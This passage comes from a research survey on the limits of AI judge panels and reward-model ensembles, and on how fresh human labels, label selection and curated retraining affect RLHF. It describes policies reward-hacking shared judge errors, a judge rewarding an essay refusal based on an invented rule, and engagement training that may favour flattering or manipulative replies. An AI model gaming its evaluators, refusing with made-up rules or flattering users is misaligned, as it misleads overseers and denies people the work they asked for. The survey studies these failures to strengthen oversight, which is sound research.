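The left side is the true rate of unanimous error, and the right side is the rate expected if the judges erred independently. Changing the voting rule does not remove the problem. Under any rule in which an extra vote to accept never causes a rejection, making wrong answers more plausible cannot lower the panel's false-positive rate. After training, Zhou's three-family panel accepted 55% of wrong answers. The rate would have been 47% if the judges had erred independently, so most of the failure came from answers that had become more convincing to each judge separately.

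### Nine judges with about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how independent real AI judges are, using nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. Each pair had labels from 100 human annotators, and a model's answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority label.

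Kohli measured how strongly each two models' errors were correlated, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always err together. The average was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts an average correlation $\bar\phi$ among $k$ judges into an effective number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

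With the same average correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes (1/0.391). In the worked case above, the correlation between judges is 0.64 when half the errors are plausible, so the three judges are equivalent to about 1.3 independent votes.

The nine-model panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. A simulated panel whose members had the same individual error patterns but voted independently reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such pair would be expected. When all nine gave the same label, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, so unanimity was much weaker evidence than it appeared.

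Choosing models from different developers did not solve this. Two models from the same developer were only slightly more correlated than two from different developers, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different developers, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.60. Keeping only the best model from each developer reduced the effective number of votes to 1.93, because the best models tended to fail on the same difficult items, and asking the models to reason first reduced it to 1.94. Kohli also tried cleverer ways of combining the votes, including one that used the correct labels to give accurate judges more weight. The reliable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and a simulated panel of independent judges.

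Some of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so a model that disagrees with most annotators on them has not necessarily made a mistake. But ambiguity explains only part of the result. On pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 independent votes. On RewardBench, a test in which judges choose the better of two answers, they were worth 1.99. Ten human labels per item were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes across the three main datasets, assuming annotators are interchangeable. People are therefore not fully independent either, but they seem to be about twice as independent as these models.

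No policy was learning to exploit Kohli's panel, so such judges' errors might coincide even more often during training.

### Judges that favour similar models

Correlated errors also affect how a judge scores another model's work. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures the similarity between two models as

$$\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}$$

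The correction for chance matters because two accurate models agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated. On questions with two options, two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark the answers of 39 models to difficult exam questions without seeing the correct answers. They used a multiple-choice version of the questions to measure the models' accuracy and their similarity to the judges. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a larger Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% against 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves,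 even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, so excluding a judge from marking its own answers does not remove the bias.

The same researchers compared 130 models available by early 2025 and found that more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. They could not say what caused the trend. If it has continued, choosing the strongest judges may also mean choosing judges that make the same mistakes.

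Diverse supervision seems to help in training too. When Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, the larger models improved more on tasks where the two models had made different mistakes. The effect remained, but was much weaker, after they controlled for the difference in accuracy.

### Preference leakage

A judge may also favour a model trained on output from the judge itself or from a related model. Li, Sun and colleagues call this *Preference Leakage* (2025). They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, one on answers written by GPT-4o and the other on answers written by Gemini 1.5. GPT-4o and Gemini then each compared the two models.

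Suppose GPT-4o gives a model trained on its outputs a win rate of 60%, and Gemini gives the same model 40%. GPT-4o's figure is 20% higher than the average of 50%. The preference leakage score is the average of this excess and the equivalent figure for Gemini judging the model trained on its own outputs.

| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Preference leakage score |
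|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, closely related versions | 8.9% |
| Same family, more distant versions | 2.8% |

The judges mostly could not tell which answers came from a model they had taught. A small classifier trained to identify the source was right for 82% of answers, compared with a third for guessing. Style and format explain part of the bias. After another model rewrote the answers to remove distinctive style, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

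The scores above come from training on complete answers. When Li and colleagues used GPT-4o and Gemini only to label pairs of answers for DPO, as in RLAIF, the score was just 5.2%. The score also compares two AI judges only with each other, not with human judgements or known answers. The near-zero score for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 could therefore mean that neither was biased, or that they had the same preferences.

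### How a judge's quirks pass through its scores

A model can also pick up a trait from data in which no reader would notice it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues describe a model that prefers owls and writes sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also comes to prefer owls. This works only if the two models share a base model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a common training method that adjusts a small set of added weights.

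An AI judge can pass a trait to the model it rates without writing any text. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral model wrote five continuations of each number sequence, and a copy of it that had been instructed to love a particular animal judged them. For each continuation, the researchers calculated how much more likely it was under the judge's instructions than under neutral ones. They labelled the highest-scoring continuation of each sequence as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected. Training the neutral model on these labels shifted it towards the judge's animal, and reversing the labels shifted it away. The effect was clearer for cats and lions than for pandas.

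*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) came closer to ordinary RLAIF by using group-relative policy optimisation with a single judge's score as the reward. The policies had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and wrote lists of invented words or numbers. The judge was the policy's own base model, prompted or trained to favour one animal, and its score was the log-probability it assigned to the list. Kim and Choi compared each run with another whose judge favoured a different animal.

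In 18 of 46 usable settings, the policy's preferences moved towards the animal its judge preferred. Judges scoring invented words favoured those that shared letters with that animal's name. The typical shift was small, changing the relative odds of the two animals' names by about 7%. Judges that preferred rude or harsh answers could also shift how the policy described itself, but they changed its implied choices by at most one percentage point.

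Kim and Choi could not detect the effect when the judge came from another model family or was a larger model. Those judges had quirks too, but they favoured different lists. On the same lists, their quirks had a correlation of at most 0.12 with those of the policy's own base model. A panel drawn from several families should therefore dilute this kind of influence, although Kim and Choi did not train a policy against a panel. Their judges scored lists by probability and wrote no verdicts, so a typical prompted judge might behave differently.

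### Which errors averaging removes

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate the errors that averaging removes from the ones it leaves. In the simplest version of their analysis, judge $j$ gives an answer the score

$$r_j = q + c + u_j$$

where $q$ is the answer's true quality, $c$ is an error common to all the judges, and $u_j$ is an error peculiar to judge $j$. With $J$ judges, the variance of the error in their average score is

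$$\mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}$$

Suppose the error that all the judges share and the error specific to each judge both have a variance of 0.5. One judge's score then has an error variance of 1. Averaging four judges' scores reduces it to 0.625, and adding more judges can't reduce it below 0.5. If the judges' errors were fully independent, averaging four scores would reduce it to 0.25.

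An error that the judges share can change which answer to a prompt scores highest only if it affects some answers more than others, as a preference for a confident tone can.

Developers might hope to detect trouble by watching for disagreement among the judges. The expected disagreement, measured as the variance of the judges' scores for the same answer, is

$$\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

The common error $c$ does not appear in this expression, so the judges' disagreement stays the same however large $c$ grows. Disagreement reveals the errors that averaging already reduces. Afrin and Shihab prove that no other calculation using only the judges' scores can recover $c$. If five judges all give an answer 8 out of 10, the answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and every judge has overrated it by 3. The scores are identical in both cases, so telling them apart takes outside information.

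Asking people only about answers on which the judges disagree would save human effort, but people would never see the answers that fool every judge. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which labelling the examples that reward models disagreed on worked no better than labelling examples chosen at random.

Best-of-N selection makes the remaining error more costly. If very large errors are rare enough, the expected overestimate of the chosen answer's quality is at most

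$$\sqrt{2v\log N}$$

where $v$ is, for normally distributed errors, the variance of the error in the average score. In the example above, with 32 answers, this limit is 2.63 for one judge, 2.08 for four and 1.86 for an unlimited number. For four independent judges it would be 1.32. These limits assume that the pattern of errors stays the same as the search continues. In reinforcement learning the policy changes, and the shared errors may grow as it does.

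The analysis also shows that shared error is hard to measure. If researchers use a stronger model as the gold judge, its random errors affect the comparison with every judge on the panel, so they look like errors the panel shares and make the panel seem worse than it is. Using two gold judges would solve this if their errors were independent of each other and of the panel's. But Afrin and Shihab's two learned gold judges, from different model families, agreed only moderately on school maths (a rank correlation of 0.42) and tended to rank answers to open-ended prompts in opposite orders (-0.21).

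### Reward-model ensembles

Researchers had tried averaging reward models well before these analyses. In 2023, Coste and colleagues used preference labels generated by a model and argued that an ensemble, a group of reward models scoring together, effectively mitigates reward hacking. Later that year, in *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested ensembles at Google using human preference data and were less optimistic.

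Researchers pretrained the same language model five times, changing only the random seed, which sets the model's initial weights and the sample of text it learns from. They then trained five reward models from each version, again with different seeds. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but they disagreed more as the policy's answers moved away from the training data. Two reward models with different pretraining chose different best answers out of 16 more than half the time. Those with the same pretraining agreed more, so they gave undeservedly high scores to one another's chosen answers.

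Ensembles of five reward models therefore worked better when each member had different pretraining than when members differed only in fine-tuning, though both kinds beat a single reward model. For two of the three tasks, the gold score came from a larger reward model trained on the same human preferences. That model could share the smaller ones' errors, so the researchers also used PaLM 2, a separate Google model, to compare answers.

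Eisenstein and colleagues tried several ways of combining the scores from an ensemble. One subtracts the standard deviation from the average, which penalises answers whose scores vary widely. If four members score an answer 2 and the fifth scores it -3, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 2, so the answer gets -1. If all five overrate an answer equally, the standard deviation is zero and the answer keeps its inflated score.

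In practice, ensembles did not correct errors that all their members had learned to reward. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic layouts. A theorem in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that as an ensemble with a shared bias grows, the policy trained on it converges to the one that best satisfies that bias.

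### When a panel helps

A panel can still improve on a typical single judge. Afrin and Shihab had a small model write 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems with known answers, then used five judges from three model families to select one answer per problem. Selecting by the judges' average score gave a correct answer about 3 percentage points more often than using a single judge did on average, and the selected answers were less overrated. The improvement was modest, and the panel found a correct answer for only 10% of the problems, although 37% had at least one among the 32. More elaborate ways of combining the scores did not clearly improve on the plain average.

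This fits Kohli's finding that panels rarely beat their best member. In 2024, Verga and colleagues found that panels of smaller, varied models outperformed single large judges. Kohli attributes the difference to Verga's study comparing panels with an average judge, while Kohli's compared them with the best one. A developer with reliable labels can identify the best judge and may not need the others. Without such labels, averaging several judges protects against relying on a poor one.

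Adding more similar judges soon adds little. Five of Kohli's nine judges already provided 90% of the panel's effective votes. Halving the average correlation between the judges' errors, from 0.39 to 0.20, would raise the number of effective votes from 2.2 to 3.5. Using judges with different pretraining can reduce this correlation, as Eisenstein and colleagues found, but judges from different companies may still make similar errors. Developers need to measure the correlation on answers from the current policy, using human judgements or known answers to identify the errors.

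A larger improvement is possible if one judge on the panel checks answers in a different way, such as by running the code or solving the problem before seeing the proposed solution. The improvement depends heavily on how the panel combines its verdicts. In a majority vote, three judges that miss a plausible error will outvote the one that finds it. If that one judge can veto answers, the panel accepts no more wrong answers than that judge would alone, but it also rejects any correct answers that judge rejects.

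## Adding fresh human labels during training: what it corrects and how much is needed

Fresh labels can correct a reward model's errors on the policy's current answers, which labels collected before training rarely cover. They help most if developers collect them before the policy has gone badly wrong. Nearly all the evidence for this comes from experiments that use a model in place of human raters.

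### Why new labels help where old ones do not

Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the starting policy's answers cites an invented study. If people compare 20,000 pairs of these answers, only about four pairs will contain exactly one answer with an invented study. That is too few to teach the reward model much, and it may overrate such answers. Suppose the policy then learns to cite invented studies in half its answers. If people now compare just 1,000 pairs of the current policy's answers, about 500 pairs will contain exactly one such answer. The reward model can learn from these, provided people notice that the studies are invented.

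Labels that arrive very late are less useful, because few pairs then contain one answer that uses the trick and one that doesn't. If a share $p$ of answers uses the trick, the probability of such a pair is $2p(1-p)$, which is 50% when half the answers use it but only about 2% when 99% do. Once every answer uses it, comparing the policy's answers with one another gives no information about the trick.

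*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) also argues, in general terms, that learning efficiently from few labels requires collecting new ones during training.

### Training in rounds

Developers usually add fresh human labels through iterated RLHF, in which they repeat the labelling, the fitting of the reward model and the training of the policy. In each new round, people compare answers generated by the previous round's policy. According to *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025), Anthropic used this method for an early version of Claude in 2022, and Meta has used it for its Llama models.

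Developers have to decide what to carry over from one round to the next. Wolf and colleagues compared the options over four rounds, using a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter model standing in for people compared answers to 1,000 instructions, and the policy then trained for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty. The same model also supplied the gold reward.

In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point. In the fourth round, it stayed positive at similar distances, regardless of how the researchers combined the labels. This was true even when the reward model learned only from the latest 1,000 labels, the same number as in the first round, so the improvement must have come at least partly from the labels being newer.

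Pooling the labels from all the rounds worked best. A mixture of old and new labels with a fixed total size did worse, so the reward model seems to have benefited from both the quantity and the freshness of the data. Averaging the reward models from different rounds was not clearly better than using only the latest one, although averaging worked better with 160-million-parameter reward models than with 70-million-parameter ones. With most methods, gains shrank after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

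Results depended heavily on which policy each round started from. They were best when each round returned to the original policy and trained it against the improved reward model, which discards the previous round's policy training but keeps what the reward model learned. When each round continued from the last policy, a policy that had over-optimised early often did not recover. Its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth round, even though the reward model was still being updated. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's answers, which leaves reinforcement learning with few distinct answers to choose between. Starting from a blend of the old and new policies' weights helped on average, but the worst runs still did not recover.

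### How often to collect labels

A round of labelling can be as short as a few dozen labels. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) compared several schedules using a 9-billion-parameter policy. One schedule collected all the labels on the starting policy's answers. Another trained a new policy after every 25,600 labels, and a third updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64. The labels came from a separate reward model, which was based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback.

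All the schedules that used fresh labels did much better than the one that labelled only the starting policy's answers. The best schedule updated after every 64 labels and also chose which answers to label, by a method described below. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched the result of using 200,000 labels on the starting policy's answers. Asghari and colleagues also project that a million fresh labels would match a billion labels on the starting policy's answers. They reached this projection by extending two fitted curves far beyond the data, as the experiment had only 200,000 training prompts.

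The result suggests a partial explanation for the sharply diminishing returns in Aouad and colleagues' formula. All their comparisons were between answers from the starting policy, so additional labels may have helped less partly because they covered the same kind of answer repeatedly.

Frequent labels alone did not keep training stable. With earlier methods of this kind, the policy improved for a while and then collapsed. In these methods, the training signal for an answer is the predicted probability that it beats the other answer in its pair, minus one half. If the reward model gives one answer a 60% chance of winning, that answer gets a signal of 0.10 and the other gets -0.10. Asghari and colleagues added a small positive constant to both signals. With a constant of 0.02, they would be 0.12 and -0.08. This change prevented the collapse without slowing learning.

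The simulated rater also decided how good the final policies were, so exploiting its mistakes would have counted as an improvement.

### Written feedback instead of scores

A comparison used to train a reward model records which answer is better, but not why. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested whether written criticism would make each label more useful. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 standing in for a human expert. They also trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment research, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the stand-in. The expert model critiqued each answer it was given and scored the answer out of 100. A proxy judge, based on the same model as the policy, supplied the rewards during training.

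The researchers measured success by the performance gap recovered,

$$\frac{\text{score achieved}-\text{starting score}}{\text{best score}-\text{starting score}}$$

where the expert gives all the scores. To find the best score, they trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 expert judgements. This raised the stories' average score by 39 points and the experiment plans' by 18. Recovering 80% of the gap for stories therefore means a gain of about 31 points. Training against the proxy judge without any expert feedback recovered 8% of the gap for stories and 39% for plans before the policy began to over-optimise.

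The most successful method was to fine-tune the proxy judge to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores, first on answers from the starting policy and then, every few hundred steps, on a fresh batch of answers from the current policy.

| Policy | Expert judgements at the start | Expert judgements in each later batch | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (stories) | 20,000 | 10,000 | 100% |
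| Qwen3-8B (stories) | 9,000 | 4,500 | about 80% |
| Qwen3-8B (stories) | 3,000 | 1,500 | about 80% |
| Haiku 4.5 (plans) | 6,000 | 3,000 | 100% |
| Haiku 4.5 (plans) | 3,000 | 1,500 | 100% |

For stories, this recovered about 80% of the gap with up to 20 times fewer expert judgements than direct training, and the whole gap with 3 times fewer. For plans, it recovered the whole gap with 10 times fewer. The totals would still be daunting for human experts. If each critique took 15 minutes, the smallest starting batch in the table would take 750 hours.

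Ye and Benton also trained a proxy judge on the expert's scores alone, using as much data as in the first row of the table. The policy over-optimised against this judge within 200 steps in every round. Each update brought the judge back into agreement with the expert on the current answers, but they soon diverged again. A judge that learned from the critiques without the scores did as well as one that learned from both, so the critiques evidently contained most of the useful information. However, the scores-only judge also gave its verdict without reasoning first, which may explain part of the difference.

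Changing the proxy judge's prompt needed far fewer expert judgements than direct training but was much less effective. The expert model wrote new grading rubrics during training, based on its criticism of recent answers. For stories, this recovered up to 35% of the gap with about 3,000 expert judgements, 50 times fewer than direct training. Most of these judgements were used to choose between rubrics and check whether the policy had begun to over-optimise. Nearly all the improvement came in the first round. For plans, new rubrics also recovered about 35%, which was no better than the judge's original prompt.

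To test what the fresh feedback contributed, Ye and Benton used the fine-tuned judge from each round to train the original story-writing policy from the beginning. The judges from the second and third rounds recovered the full gap, but the first-round judge, which had seen only the starting policy's answers, did not. The difference appeared only after several hundred steps of training. On answers close to the starting policy's, all the judges agreed with the expert about equally well, so a developer who tested them on the original answers would have seen little reason to prefer the later ones. The later judges had also learned from more feedback in total, so freshness may not explain the whole difference.

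Even when policies were trained directly on the expert's scores, their answers eventually lost their variety, and the researchers decided by hand where to stop. An expert who scores one answer at a time cannot notice that the policy keeps writing the same story. The experiment covered only two tasks, with one or two runs of each method.

### The quality of the labels

Even with fresh labels, a policy can learn to match a poor labeller's preferences while becoming less accurate. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, trained small policies with DPO on a continuous supply of new labels, using several models as labellers. The weakest labeller was a reward model based on DeBERTa, an older and much smaller kind of language model. It often rated the policies trained on its labels above their starting versions in more than 90% of comparisons, but those policies' accuracy on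 seven standard benchmarks could fall by more than 10 percentage points.

Careful human labels are expensive, so developers may want to combine a small number of them with many AI labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this. People label some pairs of answers under a strict protocol. The system tests its current reward model on these pairs, then retrieves similar pairs that nobody has checked. It retrieves up to eight for each pair the model got wrong. For each pair the model got right, it retrieves fewer as the model's confidence rises, with four at 60% confidence and one at 90%. A group of language models then labels the retrieved pairs, guided by similar examples that people have already labelled.

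Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. The researchers then used the resulting reward models and more AI labelling to filter a much larger collection, with no further human work. The final training set had 26 million pairs.

To measure how much the human labels contributed, the researchers tested versions of a single round. The reward model's average benchmark score rose by 0.1 points when language models filtered the data without human examples, which could be chance, and by 2.3 points when people filtered it. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples raised the score by 0.9 points over plain AI labelling, so a human label can improve the AI labels of many similar pairs.

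The human labels themselves varied greatly in value, depending on how people worked:

| What the annotators had | Gain in the reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidelines for judging it | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and AI assistants | 3.2 |

The full protocol required annotators to look up factual claims and to have an AI assistant run any code. Most of the benefit therefore came from people checking the answers with help, and little came from their unaided opinion. Because of that help, these labels are not fully independent of AI judgement. Language models wrote the first version of the guidelines, and an error that the annotators missed could affect both human and AI labels.

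These gains are in benchmark accuracy, which Lee and colleagues and Raychev and colleagues found to be an unreliable guide to how well a reward model will train a policy. The answers also came from public datasets, not from a policy in training. Liu and colleagues show how to get more out of human labels, but the reward model would still need labels on new kinds of answer as the policy changed.

### Which answers people should label

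If people can label only a few thousand answers, developers may do better to select those answers deliberately than at random, but the evidence is mixed.

Oh and colleagues compared training on random pairs of answers with training on pairs selected by a method. The method picks the prompts on which the policy is least certain what to write, then the pairs of answers with the largest difference in implied reward. Policies trained on the method's pairs did no better overall, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. The method helped mainly with Gemma-2B, a fragile 2-billion-parameter policy. With the DeBERTa labeller, that policy's benchmark accuracy fell by 12 points on average with random pairs, compared with 0.4 points with the method's pairs. The results with random pairs varied widely because only some runs collapsed. They suggest that random pairs do well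 because the current policy's answers are already informative.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) found that the method of choosing which answers to label matters a great deal. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote answers, and a selection method chose two for an AI judge to label. The researchers used the labels to train a policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows how much each method raised their benchmark scores, in percentage points.

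| How the method chose each pair | Gain for the policy | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| The pair whose outcome was most uncertain | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two answers that were both likely to be the best | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| The pair that might have the largest difference in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |

Policies trained with 5,000 to 10,000 labels on pairs chosen for a large predicted difference in quality were better than policies trained with 60,000 labels on randomly chosen pairs. Reward models needed more labels, about 40,000, to match training on the full original dataset.

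The Bradley-Terry formula suggests why. If two strong answers differ in reward by 0.2, a rater will prefer the better one only 55% of the time, so the label is nearly random. If they differ by 3, the rater will prefer the better one 95% of the time. A close comparison may show which of two good answers is better, but it gives the policy a weak and noisy training signal.

Other results on choosing examples selectively are mixed. Asghari and colleagues had the policy write 16 answers to each prompt and added 100 small networks to the reward model, each making its own predictions. They got their best results by requesting a label for the pair of answers on which these networks disagreed most. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) also reports that its selection method did better than older ones on a dataset of human preferences, as judged by other reward models. But when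 Ye and Benton chose examples for the proxy judge's prompt by how much its scores varied, or by how far it disagreed with the expert, the judge agreed with the expert no better than when the examples were random.

The differences between these experiments make it hard to say when selection helps. Melikidze and colleagues used answers from models of very different ability, which leave much more room to choose well than a single policy's answers do. Selection also depends on a good estimate of the reward model's uncertainty, and the methods estimated this differently.

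Unlike a sample chosen for uncertainty, a random sample gives an unbiased estimate of how often the judge overrates the current policy's answers. This helps detect reward hacking, but these experiments did not measure that benefit. A developer who chooses most answers for labelling by uncertainty could still set aside some labels for a random sample.

### Tuning a judge on a few human labels

Developers can also use human labels to adjust an AI judge's instructions until its verdicts match people's. This needs far fewer labels than training a reward model, but a small set can make the judge seem more or less accurate than it is.

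*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a commercial system in which an AI judge rated code quality from 1 to 5. Another model repeatedly rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to the reference scores. On 15 code directories that senior engineers had scored, the judge eventually matched the engineers' scores exactly 80% of the time. With the same instructions, agreement was 51.9% on the full set of 54 directories.

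The drop reflects disagreement with both people and a model. Engineers scored only the 15 directories, and a model tuned to their scores supplied the reference scores for the other 39. If the judge still matched the engineers on 12 of the 15, it matched the model on only 16 of the 39, or 41%. Some of the 23 mismatches could be the reference model's mistakes.

Fifteen items would have been too few even without any tuning. With 12 matches out of 15, the judge's true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 93%. Measuring a rate near 80% to within 5 percentage points requires about 250 items that were not used in the tuning.

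More detailed instructions did not help on the full set. Agreement fell from 46.3% to 42.6% over four rounds of stricter definitions, rules for known defects and requests to check each step. Only making the judge write its reasons before its score, instead of after, helped, raising agreement to 51.9%.

Wahi also gives an example of correct human labels that were corrupted before the optimiser used them. In a system for reviewing contracts, a software error changed some human reviewers' findings of a violation to findings of no violation. The reviewing model then appeared to be wrong when it correctly reported missing tax clauses, so the optimiser removed the tax rules from the model's instructions.

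### Experiments with real people

Very few published experiments use human raters during training and follow the policy from round to round. Wolf, Asghari, Oh, Melikidze and their colleagues all used models as raters, as did Ye and Benton.

The most detailed exception is *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 successive versions of a Meta model that plays characters in conversations on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each version, trained annotators chose between replies to recent conversations, and the team used their choices to update the reward models and then the policy. The team left out pairs of replies that differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward models would not learn to rely on these features. After the public launch, the team tested each new version for a week on randomly chosen users.

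Seven of the eight versions released after launch increased how much people used the characters, but use among active users fell by 2.9% with the twelfth version. On conversations from the public, the reward model preferred the twelfth version's replies to the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On conversations from internal testers, the figure was 43.7%. Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had over-optimised against the reward model. They decided to keep the reward model's preference rate for a new version below 65%, ideally near 60%, and the next three versions did better.

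Fresh human labels in every cycle did not prevent over-optimisation here. The team confirmed the problem by measuring what users did, a check outside the reward model. The 65% limit is a sensible precaution, but it is based on one failed version. The team also did not train a version without fresh labels for comparison, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from them. The goal was engagement, which is not the same as quality. A flattering or manipulative reply may keep someone talking, and the rise in use would count as success.

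Human raters' preferences also depend on their beliefs about what the policy can do, which a reward model that simulates a rater by scoring two answers doesn't have. In a study with human labellers, *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that a single video about an AI agent's abilities significantly changed which behaviour people preferred. It recommends showing labellers what the current policy can do as training proceeds, so that their beliefs stay accurate. The demonstrations would have to be representative, since a selection that hid the policy's failures could bias the labels.

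People are also less consistent. Wolf and colleagues' simulated rater always preferred the answer to which it gave the higher score, whereas OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT agreed with one another on only 73% of comparisons. If their errors were independent and equally common, each contractor picked the better answer about 84% of the time. When labels are right with probability $q$, the number needed to detect a small difference in quality grows by a factor of roughly

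$$\frac{1}{(2q-1)^2}$$

When $q$ is 0.84, this is about 2.2, so a result that took 1,000 perfectly consistent labels might take about 2,200 human ones. Asghari and colleagues allowed for some inconsistency by having their simulated rater choose at random, with probabilities that depended on the two scores.

Both teams used raters much larger than the models they were training. Asghari and colleagues argue that this makes their results more likely to apply to people, because people's choices may also be more complex than the policy's. But a large model can still miss problems that people would notice. The gold judge in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* gave full marks to a refusal based on an invented rule, which most people who had asked for an essay would have rejected. Simulations may therefore understate the value of human labels for catching obvious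 tricks like this, even if they overstate how much a thousand labels will help.

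## Mathematical models of human selection in loops of one or several models

Few experiments follow real raters through many rounds of training, so researchers also use mathematics to work out where such a loop would end up. Most of this theory is about recycled data, where a model generates text or pictures, people keep the ones they like, and the next model learns to imitate those. This resembles training on ratings, but results about one do not always apply to the other.

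### One model trained on its own output

Suppose one picture in every 1,000 in a training set shows a rare bird. A model learns the proportions perfectly and draws 1,000 new pictures, which become the next model's entire training set. With $q$ as the bird's share and $M$ as the number of pictures, the chance that none of them shows the bird is

$$(1-q)^M = 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

If that happens, no later model can learn that the bird exists. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues call this process "model collapse" in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). Rare cases disappear first, and eventually the output varies little and barely resembles the original data. In the simplest version of their theory, where chance in sampling is the only source of error, one kind of item eventually replaces all the others. A kind that makes up 5% of the data at the start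 has a 5% chance of being the one that remains.

The researchers also fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new generation on text from the one before. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. The model trained on real text scored 34, and later generations scored 20 to 28 points worse. When each generation also saw a random 10% of the original text, performance declined only slightly.

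### How much real data keeps the loop stable

Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, proved that enough real data can prevent collapse. Let $\lambda$ be the amount of model-made data for each unit of real data. The loop is stable if

$$\lambda\left(1+\frac{L\varepsilon}{\alpha}\right) < \frac12$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the distance between the real data and the best model that training could produce, $\alpha$ measures how clearly the data favour that model over its neighbours, and $L$ measures how sensitive this is to changes in the data. If the best model matches the real data exactly, $\varepsilon$ is zero and $\lambda$ must be below one half, so more than two thirds of the training data must be real. If $L\varepsilon/\alpha$ is 0.5, more than three quarters must be real.

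The theorem assumes unlimited samples and a first model that is close to the best one. With limited samples, the model stays near the best one but doesn't settle on it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In one experiment, an image generator trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles stayed stable with equal amounts of real and model-made data. Another, trained on faces, was stable only with less than half as much model-made data as real data. The real images were the same every time, so the loop did not need new real data.

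Later work suggests the threshold is less fixed. According to *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026), earlier studies found that errors grow without limit if each generation's data replace the previous generation's, but stay bounded if the data accumulate. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, accumulation can prevent collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. Without those assumptions, collapse can happen arbitrarily fast. Researchers also define collapse differently. *Position* (2025) gives an example in which errors grow without limit but variety does not disappear, so the model has collapsed under some definitions but not others.

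### When people choose what to keep

None of these results involves anyone choosing between outputs. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, added that step. Image generators such as Midjourney offer a user four pictures, and the one the user picks may end up in a future training set. The researchers model the choice with the Bradley-Terry formula, extended to any number of candidates. They assume that people's preferences stay fixed and that each new model reproduces the selected data perfectly. With many candidates per choice, the probability of an output $x$ after $t$ rounds is proportional to

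$$p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}$$

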